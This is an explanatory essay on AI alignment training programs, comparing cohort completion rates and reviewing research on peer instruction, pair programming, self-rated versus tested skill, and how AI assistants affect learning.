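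BlueDot Impact's June 2024 alignment course was a facilitated cohort, with weekly online discussions followed by a project of about 20 hours. Jones's review for BlueDot, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024), reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, so 28% of participants submitted a high-quality project. Any of 67%, 50% or 28% could be reported as the completion rate. Attendance fell unevenly, and BlueDot had to disband some small groups. Their remaining members had to move to another group or meeting time, which some found frustrating.

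TARA, the Australian program that covered ARENA's material one Saturday a week, had the highest completion rate of the programs with a clear completion requirement. Its organizers chose 21 of 46 applicants based on written applications, without interviews. Each of the 21 paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project. Nineteen did, a rate of 90%. With only 21 people, that result is compatible with a long-run rate between about 70% and 99%.

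In autumn 2022, students at Harvard and MIT ran a free introductory course based on the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, about 60 (46%) were still attending late in the course. The groups had more help than most student societies could offer, since over a dozen organizers each worked more than ten hours a week and almost all discussion leaders had done research on the subject. Members read the material during the meeting, so nobody fell behind on homework. Two smaller groups on AI policy kept 14 of their 15 members. The order of topics may have contributed to the dropout in the main course. Many participants liked the material on the inner workings of models best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left.

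The Moonshot Alignment Program, which aimed to have participants work on the hardest parts of alignment for up to five weeks, had the lowest rate, about 5%. According to *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, its organizer's account, 298 people signed up, about half of them with doctorates, and about 15 took part. The account mostly blames a disorganized start that came two weeks late. The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on the team could write it. Software meant to speed up the reviews took days to fix, and the reading guides needed far more mathematics than the team had expected. These problems all arose before the first meeting, so the 5% reflects the organizing more than the participants' persistence.

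| Cohort | Selection | Incentive | What counts as finishing | Share of starters | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Collab Germany, winter 2023 | Almost none | Certificate | Completing, without a project | 30 of 63 (48%) | 25% |
| AI Safety Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 82 of 83 accepted | Certificate | Completing, without a project | 38 of 60 (63%) | 46% |
| Machine Learning Safety Scholars, 2022 | Just over 100 of 450+ | $4,500 stipend | Passing all but two assignments | 63 of 104 (61%) | 14% at most |
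| BlueDot Impact, June 2024 | By application | Certificate; project prizes | Submitting a project | 50% | Not given |
| TARA, 2025 | 21 of 46 | A$150 deposit, A$165 back | 10 of 14 Saturdays and a project | 19 of 21 (90%) | 41% |
| Harvard and MIT, 2022 | About 130 of 230+ | None stated | Still attending late in the course | About 60 of 130 (46%) | 26% at most |
| Moonshot Alignment Program | Application review | None stated | Taking part at all | Not given | About 5% |

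The programs rank differently in the last two columns. A much larger share of starters finished in TARA than in the German summer round, but a slightly smaller share of applicants did, because TARA turned away more than half of its applicants. The share of starters is more useful to a member, while the share of applicants is more useful for estimating how many trained people a recruitment drive will produce. Having few places can by itself lower a program's share of applicants who finish.

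None of these cohorts is a group of friends working through a reading list without an organizer. Such groups rarely record how many people take part, and even the Berkeley group of 2022, which left a rough record, has no completion rate.

### What explains the gaps

Cohorts that keep most of their members tend to select them carefully, put some money at stake, meet at fixed times or meet in person. Programs often do several of these at once, so one program's completion rate can't show which of them kept people enrolled. For example, 26 of 27 participants finished the eighth round of ARENA, which is highly selective and brings people to London full time.

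Selecting people for ability doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from dropping out. Machine Learning Safety Scholars accepted fewer than one in four applicants, and about 40% of those it accepted dropped out, while TARA accepted nearly half and lost two people. Woodside found no significant relationship between dropping out and earlier courses in machine learning or mathematics, or the factors used to assess applications. This analysis covered only admitted applicants, so it is weak evidence of how the 350 or so who were rejected would have done. It does suggest that among reasonably strong applicants, the weaker ones aren't especially likely to leave. Those who left had other commitments or had misjudged the hours.

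The evidence on how money affects completion is confusing. The Scholars received a $4,500 stipend and 61% finished, while TARA's participants paid a deposit of at most about a fortieth of that and 90% finished. But the workloads were very different. TARA's participants spent roughly eleven hours a week on the course, including the Saturday, and the Scholars were supposed to spend 30 to 40. A stipend and a deposit also do different things. Most of the Scholars who graduated reported that they couldn't have taken part without the money, so the stipend let people who needed an income join. However, staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two seemed to have enrolled intending to copy everything and collect the stipend.

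A deposit may work mainly by deterring people who are likely to quit. Someone who half expects to drop out in week three won't want to hand over A$150, and people who withdraw before paying aren't counted as starters. In that case the deposit raises the completion rate without making anyone more persistent. It would still help organizers, since pairs work better when both members turn up, but it wouldn't produce more finishers from the same pool of applicants. The MOOC figures on paying students have the same ambiguity.

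The effect of fixed meetings is hardest to assess, because every cohort in the table had them. Comparing cohorts with MOOCs doesn't help much, because MOOCs also lack selection and, usually, any contact with staff. BlueDot's figures come a little closer to isolating the effect of structure, since they compare rounds of the same course. In the March 2024 round, 36% of participants submitted a project. For June, BlueDot kept people in the same group for the project phase instead of reshuffling them, gave them proposal and write-up templates, asked them to set weekly goals, and showed them good examples. The submission rate rose to 50%, even though attendance at session eight was slightly lower than in March. Participants often said the sessions made them accountable. The two rounds had different participants, and Jones isn't sure which of the changes helped, but the rise is what one would expect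 if structure matters.

The best comparison for in-person meetings is between the Harvard and MIT student groups. They followed the same curriculum in the same semester, but MIT lost noticeably more participants. Harvard's group had an office with food and space to work, while MIT's met in whichever classrooms were free. But MIT's program also started later, fewer of its participants had joined with friends, and the organizers wondered whether MIT students dislike reading groups. AIS Collab Germany ran in-person and online groups in the same round, but its report gives completion figures only for the whole round, so the two formats can't be compared.

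TARA asked its participants how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. The actual completion rate was 90%, so the program seems to have roughly doubled people's chances of finishing.

The 41.8% figure is weak evidence, though. All 19 people who answered had finished, so it leaves out the two who dropped out. The respondents were guessing how they would have done alone, and they had just spent fourteen Saturdays in a program they liked, which could well make studying alone look worse. The organizers may also have asked about a bigger task than the one participants had completed. TARA left out reinforcement learning and some other material, and its organizers estimate that the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at the same pace. The figure could just as easily be too high. People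 are usually too optimistic about courses they mean to finish alone, as the 15% completion rate among edX learners who intended to finish suggests, and the true chance for someone working alone with ARENA's notebooks could be far below 41.8%.

An experiment would be better than asking people. The MOOC researchers ran randomized trials, but only of interventions much weaker than a cohort, such as a planning exercise or a suggestion to find a partner. Alignment programs use stronger interventions but haven't randomized them. An organizer could ask a random half of the accepted applicants for a refundable deposit, or randomly place some people in groups and give the others the same material and deadlines to follow alone. The completion rate would have to include everyone assigned, even people put off by the deposit. If the true completion rates were 50% and 70%, a trial with about 90 people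 in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TARA was much too small, but AI Safety Collab's spring 2025 round, with 236 people in groups, was large enough.

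## What people learn from one another

Members who stay in a cohort to the end spend much of their time talking to each other. Researchers have mostly studied what students learn from such discussions in university science courses, where a professor chose the questions, corrected the answers and set the exams. A self-organized cohort has nobody in that role, so it matters how much of the benefit comes from the other students rather than the professor.

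### A vote, a discussion and another vote

The best-studied way of getting students to teach each other is peer instruction. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, introduced it in 1991 because students seemed to learn very little physics from lectures. Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, describe how it works:

1. The teacher talks briefly about one central idea, then asks a multiple-choice question that tests whether students understand it.
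2. Students think for a minute or two and vote without talking to anyone.
3. For two to four minutes they discuss the question with their neighbors. The teacher urges them to convince each other by giving reasons, and walks around listening.
4. Everyone votes again.
5. The teacher explains the answer.

Students do the reading before class and earn a little credit for answering questions about it. Their votes in class don't affect their grades, but the exams contain similar questions. Writing good questions is hard because the wrong answers have to be tempting, and the best wrong answers come from earlier students' mistakes.

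An alignment course could ask students about a researcher who trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal signals and finds that it tells true statements from false ones 95% of the time. Does this prove that the model relies on that information when it answers questions? It doesn't, because the information can be present without affecting the answers, though many beginners would say yes. To find out whether the model relies on it, the researcher would have to change those signals and see whether the answers change too.

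The teacher can use the first vote to decide whether a discussion is worth having. Crouch and Mazur found that discussion helps most when about half the class is right beforehand, and they recommend questions that 35% to 70% of students get right alone. Above 70%, the class has little to gain from discussion. Below 35%, the question may be ambiguous, or too few students may understand the idea to have a useful discussion.

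If students pair up at random and a share *p* of the class has the right answer, the chance that a pair has one right and one wrong answer is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when half the class is right, but only 18% when 90% or 10% of the class is right.

At Harvard, most students who changed their answers during a discussion moved from a wrong answer to the right one. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one only 6% of the time.

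### Gains on physics tests

A class that starts with high scores has less room to improve than one that starts with low scores. To compare them, physics teachers use the normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

*g* = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average percentage scores on a test before and after the course. A class that goes from 40% to 70% gains 30 of a possible 60 points, so *g* = 30/60 = 0.5. A class that goes from 70% to 85% gains 15 of a possible 30 points, so its *g* is also 0.5.

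*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake 1998) compared 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students in high schools, colleges and universities. Students took a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics before and after the course, usually the Force Concept Inventory, which uses everyday language so that beginners can understand the questions. Hake measured each course by its normalized gain, *g*, the fraction of the possible improvement in the average score that the class achieved. The 14 courses that relied on lectures had an average *g* of 0.23. The other 48, which made substantial use of activities that gave students immediate feedback through discussion with peers or teachers, averaged 0.48. None of the lecture courses reached 0.3, and neither did seven of the interactive ones. Hake found that these seven often had problems such as poorly trained instructors or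 exams that barely tested understanding.

Hake asked colleagues to send in their results, and warns that teachers with small gains seldom do so. The 0.48 figure is therefore better evidence of what interactive courses can achieve than of what the average teacher would get by switching. It also covers feedback from teachers, not only from peers.

Crouch and Mazur report ten years of results from Harvard. In 1990, the last year of lectures, the calculus-based physics course had a *g* of 0.25. In 1991, the first year of peer instruction, it was 0.49, and by 1997 it had reached 0.74. Some of the later rise probably came from other changes, since the course also got a new mechanics text, better reading assignments and workshops where students solved problems in groups.

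A second Harvard course, which used less mathematics, had a *g* of 0.65 with peer instruction in 1998, 0.40 with lectures in 1999, and 0.63 with peer instruction again in 2000. A different instructor gave the lectures, however, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

Students who spent less class time watching someone solve equations still solved them at least as well. When Harvard reused its entirely quantitative 1985 final exam in 1991, the average score rose from 63% to 69%. In *Peer Instruction*, Fagen, Crouch and Mazur (2002) surveyed teachers who used peer instruction elsewhere and also found larger gains than with traditional teaching, although these teachers had chosen the method.

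### Other subjects and methods

Peer instruction is a form of active learning, in which students do more in class than listen and take notes. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared active learning with lectures in undergraduate courses. Across 158 studies of test scores, students in active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher, which would move a student from the middle of a lecture class to the 68th percentile. In the 67 studies that reported failure rates, 21.8% of students failed or withdrew with active learning, compared with 33.8% with lectures.

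Weak study designs don't seem to explain why students scored higher with active learning than with lectures. The 16 experiments that assigned students at random, or taught the same students both ways, had an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 across all the studies. Active learning also had its largest effect in classes of 50 or fewer, which is encouraging for small groups. But all the instructors were volunteers, and Freeman and colleagues say they don't know whether instructors required to use active learning would do as well. The methods ranged from a few clicker questions to courses with no lectures, so the 0.47 doesn't measure the effect of discussion among students.

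Later analyses have mostly confirmed that active learning helps, but the size of the benefit varies. According to McMaster University, Kozanitis and Nenciovici combined 104 papers on humanities and social science courses, with 15,896 students, and again found higher test scores with active learning. This result is relevant to alignment reading groups, whose discussions are often more like a philosophy seminar than a physics class. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures* reports an effect on achievement of 0.29 for a method in which small teams work through structured worksheets. That is well below the 0.47 in the 2014 analysis, though the method reduced failure rates about as much. *Active learnings impact on student course performance in STEM varies by type* updated the 2014 analysis with 134 studies of exam scores from 2010 to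 2017 and found that the benefit depends on the type of active learning and how much of it a course uses.

The least encouraging result, and the one most specific to Mazur's method, comes from *Mazur's Peer Instruction in Medical Education* (Aldalou, Kizer and colleagues, 2026), a review of 17 studies with 2,166 medical and dental students. Students gave more right answers after a discussion than before it, but in the four studies that compared later test results with those of a control group, peer instruction had no significant effect. Four studies can easily miss a real benefit, and some of the control groups may have had good teaching too. Still, a rise in right answers over a few minutes is weaker evidence of learning than a difference on a later test.

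### Learning or copying

A rise in correct answers between two votes might only mean that students copied whoever seemed most confident. Smith and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, with about 350 students in an undergraduate genetics course at the University of Colorado. Over a semester they used 16 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair tested the same concept with different cover stories.

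Students answered an opening question alone, discussed it with their neighbors and answered it again, then answered a follow-up question alone. They didn't see the right answers or the class's votes until they had finished, so they had no help from the teacher. On average, 52% answered the opening question correctly at first and 68% did after the discussion, while 73% answered the follow-up question correctly.

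Porter, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Instruction*, reproduce the paths that students took through the three votes:

| Opening question, alone | Opening question, after discussion | Share of answers | Right on the follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 90% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | 77% |
| Right | Wrong | 4% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 28% | 44% |

Of the students who switched from a wrong answer to the right one, 77% also got a follow-up question right when they answered alone and the cover story had changed, compared with 44% of those who were wrong both times. Some of that gap may exist because the students who switched were closer to understanding the concept to begin with. Even so, the 77% is hard to explain by copying alone, because students who had only copied a neighbor's answer should have struggled with the follow-up.

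Smith and colleagues also looked at the hardest questions, which only 16% of students got right at first, 32% after discussion, and 54% on the follow-up question. If students form groups of three at random, about 59% of groups (0.84³) will have nobody with the right answer. The researchers concluded that most groups must have started without anyone who knew the answer, and that some students in those groups worked it out together. They inferred this from the class's scores, so it is less direct than the rest of the evidence.

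Of the students who were wrong twice, 44% got the follow-up question right, while blind guessing among four options would give 25%. According to Inside Higher Ed, the researchers speculated that these students had begun to make sense of the concept but could apply it only to a fresh question.

Another possible explanation is that people may do better on a follow-up question because they have spent longer on the topic. Bruff (2009), in *Article*, a commentary on the experiment, suggests having some students discuss the opening question while others spend the same time thinking about it alone. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that students learned something during those minutes, but not how much they learned from the discussion. Bruff also asks whether the gains would last until the final exam. Crouch and Mazur have some evidence that they do. At the end of a semester, their students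 answered open questions that put the same ideas in a new physical setting, and did about as well as they had right after the discussions, though by then they had also had a semester of other teaching.

Porter and colleagues repeated the experiment in two small computing courses, computer architecture with 51 students and theory of computation, which involves writing proofs, with 45. A coin toss decided which question in each pair came first, and the instructors enforced silence during the solo votes. In the architecture course, 50% answered correctly at first, about 73% after discussion and about 65% on the follow-up question. In the theory course, the figures were 49%, 59% and roughly 50%, so the class as a whole did barely better on the follow-up question than before discussion.

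Porter and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion. In the theory course, only 62% of the students who had been right both times on the opening question got the follow-up question right, compared with 90% in genetics. They take this as a sign that its follow-up questions were harder to recognize as the same problem, so they compare the other students with this group. In each of the three courses, students who switched from wrong to right did 85% to 89% as well on the follow-up question as those who had been right all along. Adjusting this way is a reasonable test of whether discussion brings students who were wrong up to the level of those who were right. But the unadjusted result is more relevant to whether people can use an idea in an unfamiliar setting, and it was disappointing in the subject most like theoretical alignment work.

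### Without the teacher

The students in the 2009 experiment learned without any explanation from the teacher, which is the best argument for self-organized cohorts in this literature. A follow-up, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, compared discussion with explanation. For each pair of questions, the 150 students in a genetics course for biology majors discussed the first question, heard the instructor explain it, or did both, with the method chosen at random. Discussion alone and explanation alone improved their scores about equally. Doing both improved them far more but took longer, averaging 4 minutes 42 seconds, compared with just under three minutes for discussion and just under two for explanation.

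The strongest students gained the least from explanation alone, which suggests that they benefit from having to explain things to others. Someone who explains an idea has to put the steps in order and often discovers that one is missing. One of the computing students wrote that explaining "helps us formalize the logic of why we chose that answer". Disagreement also helps people catch misreadings they might never notice when studying alone, because someone else in the cohort may describe the same paper quite differently.

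However, even the students in the 2011 experiment who only discussed the question learned the correct answer, but not the explanation, before they moved on. Groups that work through ARENA's notebooks are in a similar position because the notebooks come with solutions. A reading group has no source of correct answers unless someone present knows the subject, as most of the discussion leaders at Harvard and MIT did. Most of the leaders in the Berkeley group were new to the course.

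Without an answer key, a group may never discover the mistakes its members share. If half of all newcomers misunderstand an idea, one in eight random groups of three will have nobody who understands it. Members of real groups often have similar backgrounds and have just read the same article, so they are probably more likely than strangers to make the same mistake. Some of the groups in Colorado reasoned their way out of such mistakes, but they were working on a well-designed question that a reading group might not think to ask.

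Groups can also talk people out of good answers. *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?* reports that students who saw a graph of the class's first votes before voting again were 30% more likely to switch from a less common answer to the most common one. A study group that starts by asking its most confident member for an opinion might have the same problem.

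Members can easily avoid this by writing down their answers before anyone speaks. They don't need clickers, since Crouch and Mazur saw no significant change in learning when they replaced paper forms and a show of hands with an electronic system. A group can also have one member prepare two or three questions each week, with plausible wrong answers and a source for the right one. That takes work, and beginners don't know which mistakes are common. Members can now ask a chatbot to write questions and explain the answers, but none of these experiments used a chatbot.

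In each of two computing courses, 44% of students thought a group needs someone who knows the answer, while 31% disagreed in the architecture course and 22% in the theory course. These impressions are weak evidence, since learners often misjudge how much they have learned. They do fit the view that novices need a good deal of guidance, though education researchers dispute that view.

Open research questions present a more basic difficulty, because nobody knows the answers yet. Scheffer notes in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.* that the genetics experiment covered only conceptual questions. Each of these had one correct option, which the teacher knew. A study group can sometimes settle a disagreement by experiment, for example by testing whether a chatbot hides its mistakes from angry users. It can't do this for a question like whether today's training methods will still work on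 much more capable systems. Discussing such a question may teach people to give better reasons and find weak points in an argument, which researchers need to do, but agreement within the group is not much evidence that its answer is right.

### Two people at one keyboard

Participants in ARENA and TARA, and in the groups of *ARENA in 12 weeks*, spend more time on pair programming than on discussion. While one partner types, the other checks the work and suggests what to do next. Running the code reveals some of their mistakes, because code that doesn't run or fails a test is wrong even if both partners thought it was right.

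Much of the research on pair programming tests whether pairs get more done. For *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 professional programmers for a day, 99 to work alone and the rest in 98 pairs. Overall, the pairs were neither significantly faster nor more often correct, and they needed 84% more total working hours to do the tasks correctly. On the more complex of two systems, though, their share of correct solutions was 48% higher, and mainly junior programmers benefited. *The Effectiveness of Pair Programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) combined the experiments published by then and found that pairs finished simple tasks sooner and did better work on complex ones, but spent more total effort. It also found signs that studies with unimpressive results had gone unpublished.

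A company has to pay for those extra hours, but a study group may not mind them, since its members are there to learn. The most relevant results for such a group come from classrooms. *Empirical Studies of Pair Programming for CS/SE Teaching in Higher Education* (Salleh, Mendes and Grundy, 2011) reviewed 74 papers and found that pairing raised students' marks on assignments. This evidence has the same weakness as a second vote in peer instruction, because a good mark on a shared program may mean only that one of the pair knew how to write it.

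Of the 14 factors that Salleh and colleagues examined, students' skill level had the most influence on how well pair programming worked. *The Benefits of Pairing by Ability* (Braught, MacCormick and Wahls, 2010) found that weaker students did better with a partner of similar ability than with a random one. A likely reason is that a stronger partner takes over the hard parts while the weaker one watches. Taking turns at the keyboard helps only a little, because someone can type what their partner dictates without understanding it.

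Two people who know exactly the same things have little to teach each other. The genetics results suggest that strong students benefit from explaining, but that weak students don't always benefit from discussion. In the genetics course for students with other majors, the weakest students gained almost as much from the instructor's explanation alone as from discussion followed by explanation. For a self-organized cohort, the safest choice is probably to pair people who are close in skill but have read or built different things.

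Members can also borrow the design of the 2009 experiment to check whether both partners are learning. After a pair finishes a notebook, each person does a changed version of one exercise alone, such as finding the circuit for a different kind of sentence, without looking at the original solution. If only one of them can do it, the pair should go back over the material, with the person who couldn't do it explaining each step.

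## Whether participants gain skill or only confidence

Study partners can find out which of them have a skill by each doing a modified version of an exercise alone. End-of-course feedback forms usually measure how much people feel they have learned, which is easier to assess.

There are three main ways to measure what a participant has learned. A self-rating is the participant's own opinion. A test score counts how many tasks with known answers they got right. With judged work, someone who knows the subject grades something the participant made. These measures can give different results. After a course on evaluations, Tom, the quick programmer who wrote the angry prompts, might rate himself 8 out of 10 and do well on a quiz about test design. He might then hand in an evaluation in which the angry prompts are again longer than the calm ones, a mistake that only someone grading the evaluation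 would notice.

Work judged by experts is closest to research, but judging it takes their time. A cohort can often do without experts for small programming exercises. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial of software for learning to code, researchers scored answers automatically and had experts grade them too. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, although the experts could give partial credit. A research project has no answer key, so someone has to read it to assess it.

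### ARENA's surveys

The best-documented case in the alignment field is ARENA's eighth round, held in May and June 2026. The 26 people who finished it rated their skills on a ten-point scale before the first day and again on the last. ARENA did the same with the 29 people in its seventh round, held in January and February. About 370 people applied to the seventh round and 571 to the eighth.

| Average self-rating, before → after | Seventh round | Eighth round |
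|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Finding a circuit | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Building a DQN agent (a program that learns from rewards) | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

Ratings rose by about three points in each subject and by more than four on some tasks. Some of that rise must reflect real gains in skill, because participants had passed a coding test and an interview and then spent weeks doing exercises full time with help from teaching assistants. The surveys are much less informative about how large those gains were.

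Participants also estimated how long it would have taken them to reach the same level alone. In the eighth round, the averages were 2.6 weeks for the basics, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations, a total of 9.6 weeks. The comparable part of the five-week course is the first four weeks, since the estimates don't cover the final week of projects. The seventh round's total was 9.4 weeks.

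The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4, although ARENA had added material to that week. This may be because AI assistants had become better tutors. Some participants may also have been estimating for less material, since several reported that they or others had covered only about half of the week's material. One participant thought speed was beside the point because the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", so that person might never have finished alone.

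### Why the ratings are hard to trust

Self-ratings can understate what participants learn, because beginners don't know how much there is to learn. Suppose a participant rates herself 5 in reinforcement learning on the first day, then discovers how little she knew, and rates herself 6 at the end. The survey records a gain of one point, but by her new standards she started at 2 and gained four. Some participants in ARENA's sixth round, in autumn 2025, reported that their ratings understated their progress for this reason.

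ARENA has since asked people at the end of the course how accurate their first self-ratings were. In the seventh round, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and correctly. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, two thought they had been too high, and a sizable minority thought they had been too low. Errors in the first rating can therefore make a gain look bigger or smaller than it was, depending on whether the rating was too low or too high.

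Ratings also depend on who is rating. The eighth round was more selective than the seventh and had more people who held or were pursuing doctorates, yet its participants rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning and evaluations at the start, and lower in every subject at the end. ARENA suggests that doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know, and doesn't think the group was weaker. That seems plausible, but it means that modesty alone can move an average by about a point, a third of the gain the surveys report.

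The surveys have no comparison group either. People who give up five weeks for a course like this would probably have studied some of the material anyway, and six of the 26 already had jobs in AI safety lined up. Participants were also giving their ratings to an organization that had just taught, housed and fed them for weeks, which probably discouraged low ratings. ARENA could easily get a rough comparison from people it selected who couldn't attend. There were eight in the eighth round and nine in the seventh. If they filled in the same two surveys, five weeks apart, ARENA would see how much ratings rise without the course. Seventeen people is a small group, and some of them may have been too busy to study at all, but the comparison would still be better than none.

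The evaluations week gives the clearest reason to doubt that participants' confidence reflects skill. Their average self-rating at the end was higher than in interpretability or reinforcement learning. Yet they complained of getting less immediate feedback on their work that week, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including on baselines and statistical significance. People who can't yet tell the two apart will have trouble judging their own skill at designing evaluations. They may have learned a lot, since the material was easier, but they may also be confident because they haven't yet found their mistakes.

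### Feeling that one has learned

Pleasant teaching can also raise people's ratings without teaching them more. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this by randomly splitting 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard between two rooms for two 90-minute classes. In the class on static equilibrium, students in one room listened to a polished lecturer who solved the sample problems for them. Students in the other room first tried the problems in small groups with an instructor's help, then saw the same solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the class on fluids.

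Both rooms had the same handouts and slides. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a twelve-question multiple-choice test. The person who wrote the tests hadn't seen the teaching materials, and the instructors hadn't seen the tests.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of the 17 interviewed, 15 described the active classes as disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 10 had worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign that they weren't learning. How much they felt they had learned depended mostly on how effective they thought the instructor was, which they judged largely by how clear, organized and smooth the explanations were. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning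 somewhat more accurately.

The tests came right after class, so this experiment doesn't measure what students remembered weeks later. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a similar pattern in a survey without random assignment, where 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the bias may depend on the learners. In the randomized trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have degrees, may be better at judging their own learning. Many ARENA participants are just as advanced, though in a different subject.

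This bias could affect ARENA in either direction. The course consists mostly of pair programming, which is hard work, and the Harvard result suggests that people may underrate what they learn that way. But participants praised the patient teaching assistants and the lively office, and the seventh round, which enjoyed the course more (9.7 out of 10, against 8.8), also ended with higher ratings. The safer conclusion is that organizers shouldn't choose between formats by asking members which one taught them more. A reading group whose host explains each paper fluently could easily get better reviews, but teach its members less, than a group that struggles through a notebook.

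Deslauriers and colleagues recommend warning students early that effort can feel like failure. In another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why this happens, and by the end of the semester over 65% of students reported a better opinion of active learning. A volunteer could give that talk at a study group's first meeting. The researchers also recommend an early test, so that people can compare how much they think they have learned with a score.

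### Tests and graded work in alignment programs

Some alignment programs have graded their participants. About 61% of the Machine Learning Safety Scholars passed enough assignments to graduate, and judges rated just over half of the projects from BlueDot's June 2024 course as high-quality. Both results are better evidence of skill than self-ratings, but they don't show how much people gained, because some participants could probably have done good work before the course.

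ARENA applicants take a coding test to get in, which shows that participants were good programmers when they arrived. If participants took a similar test of the course material on the first day and again on the last, ARENA would have a measure of learning in addition to the ratings.

Its survey already covers the right tasks. Instead of asking people how confident they are that they could build a DQN agent, the organizers could have them build one alone in two hours, then run the code to see if the agent learns. Most people would fail on the first day, which is unpleasant but gives an accurate baseline. Evaluations that participants design would need a human grader, ideally one who doesn't know whether each piece comes from the start or the end of the course. A self-organized cohort could run the coding test for free and swap its written work with another group for grading.

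Any test of participants' skill now has to account for AI assistants. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe online pilots of an experiment on programmers. In one pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could watch screen recordings. Since some paid volunteers ignored the rule, members of a study group working at home might too, so the test should take place in person or on a shared screen.

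Completion rates have the same problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026, according to FutureEd) analyzed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. According to Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve after ChatGPT's release, and their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. A member who has an assistant fill in every ARENA notebook has completed the course by most definitions, so a high completion rate is weaker evidence of learning than it was a few years ago.

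### Learning with an AI assistant

The clearest warning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Some classes used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, others used a tutor version of the same model that gave hints instead of solutions, and the rest had no AI. Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. On a later exam taken without the tools, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI.

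Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. They would probably have rated both chatbots favorably in an end-of-course survey.

An AI tutor can also do better than a good class. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial in which Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active physics classes, a much harder standard than lectures. Their paper is titled *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*. The tutor used the same activities as the class and the feedback notes Kestin had planned to use himself. According to KQED, it was also told to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The researchers recommend such tutors for a first introduction to hard material, so that class time can go to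 projects and group work. That would suit a study cohort too, but an experienced teacher prepared this tutor for this course, and a beginner using a general chatbot wouldn't have that preparation.

The experiment closest to alignment training is by Shen, who did the work in an Anthropic fellowship program, and Tamkin, an Anthropic employee. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that people who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

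The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find them. They also reported learning more, so here, unlike in the Turkey study, self-ratings correctly showed which group had learned more.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it:

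| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
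| Had it repeatedly find or check their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

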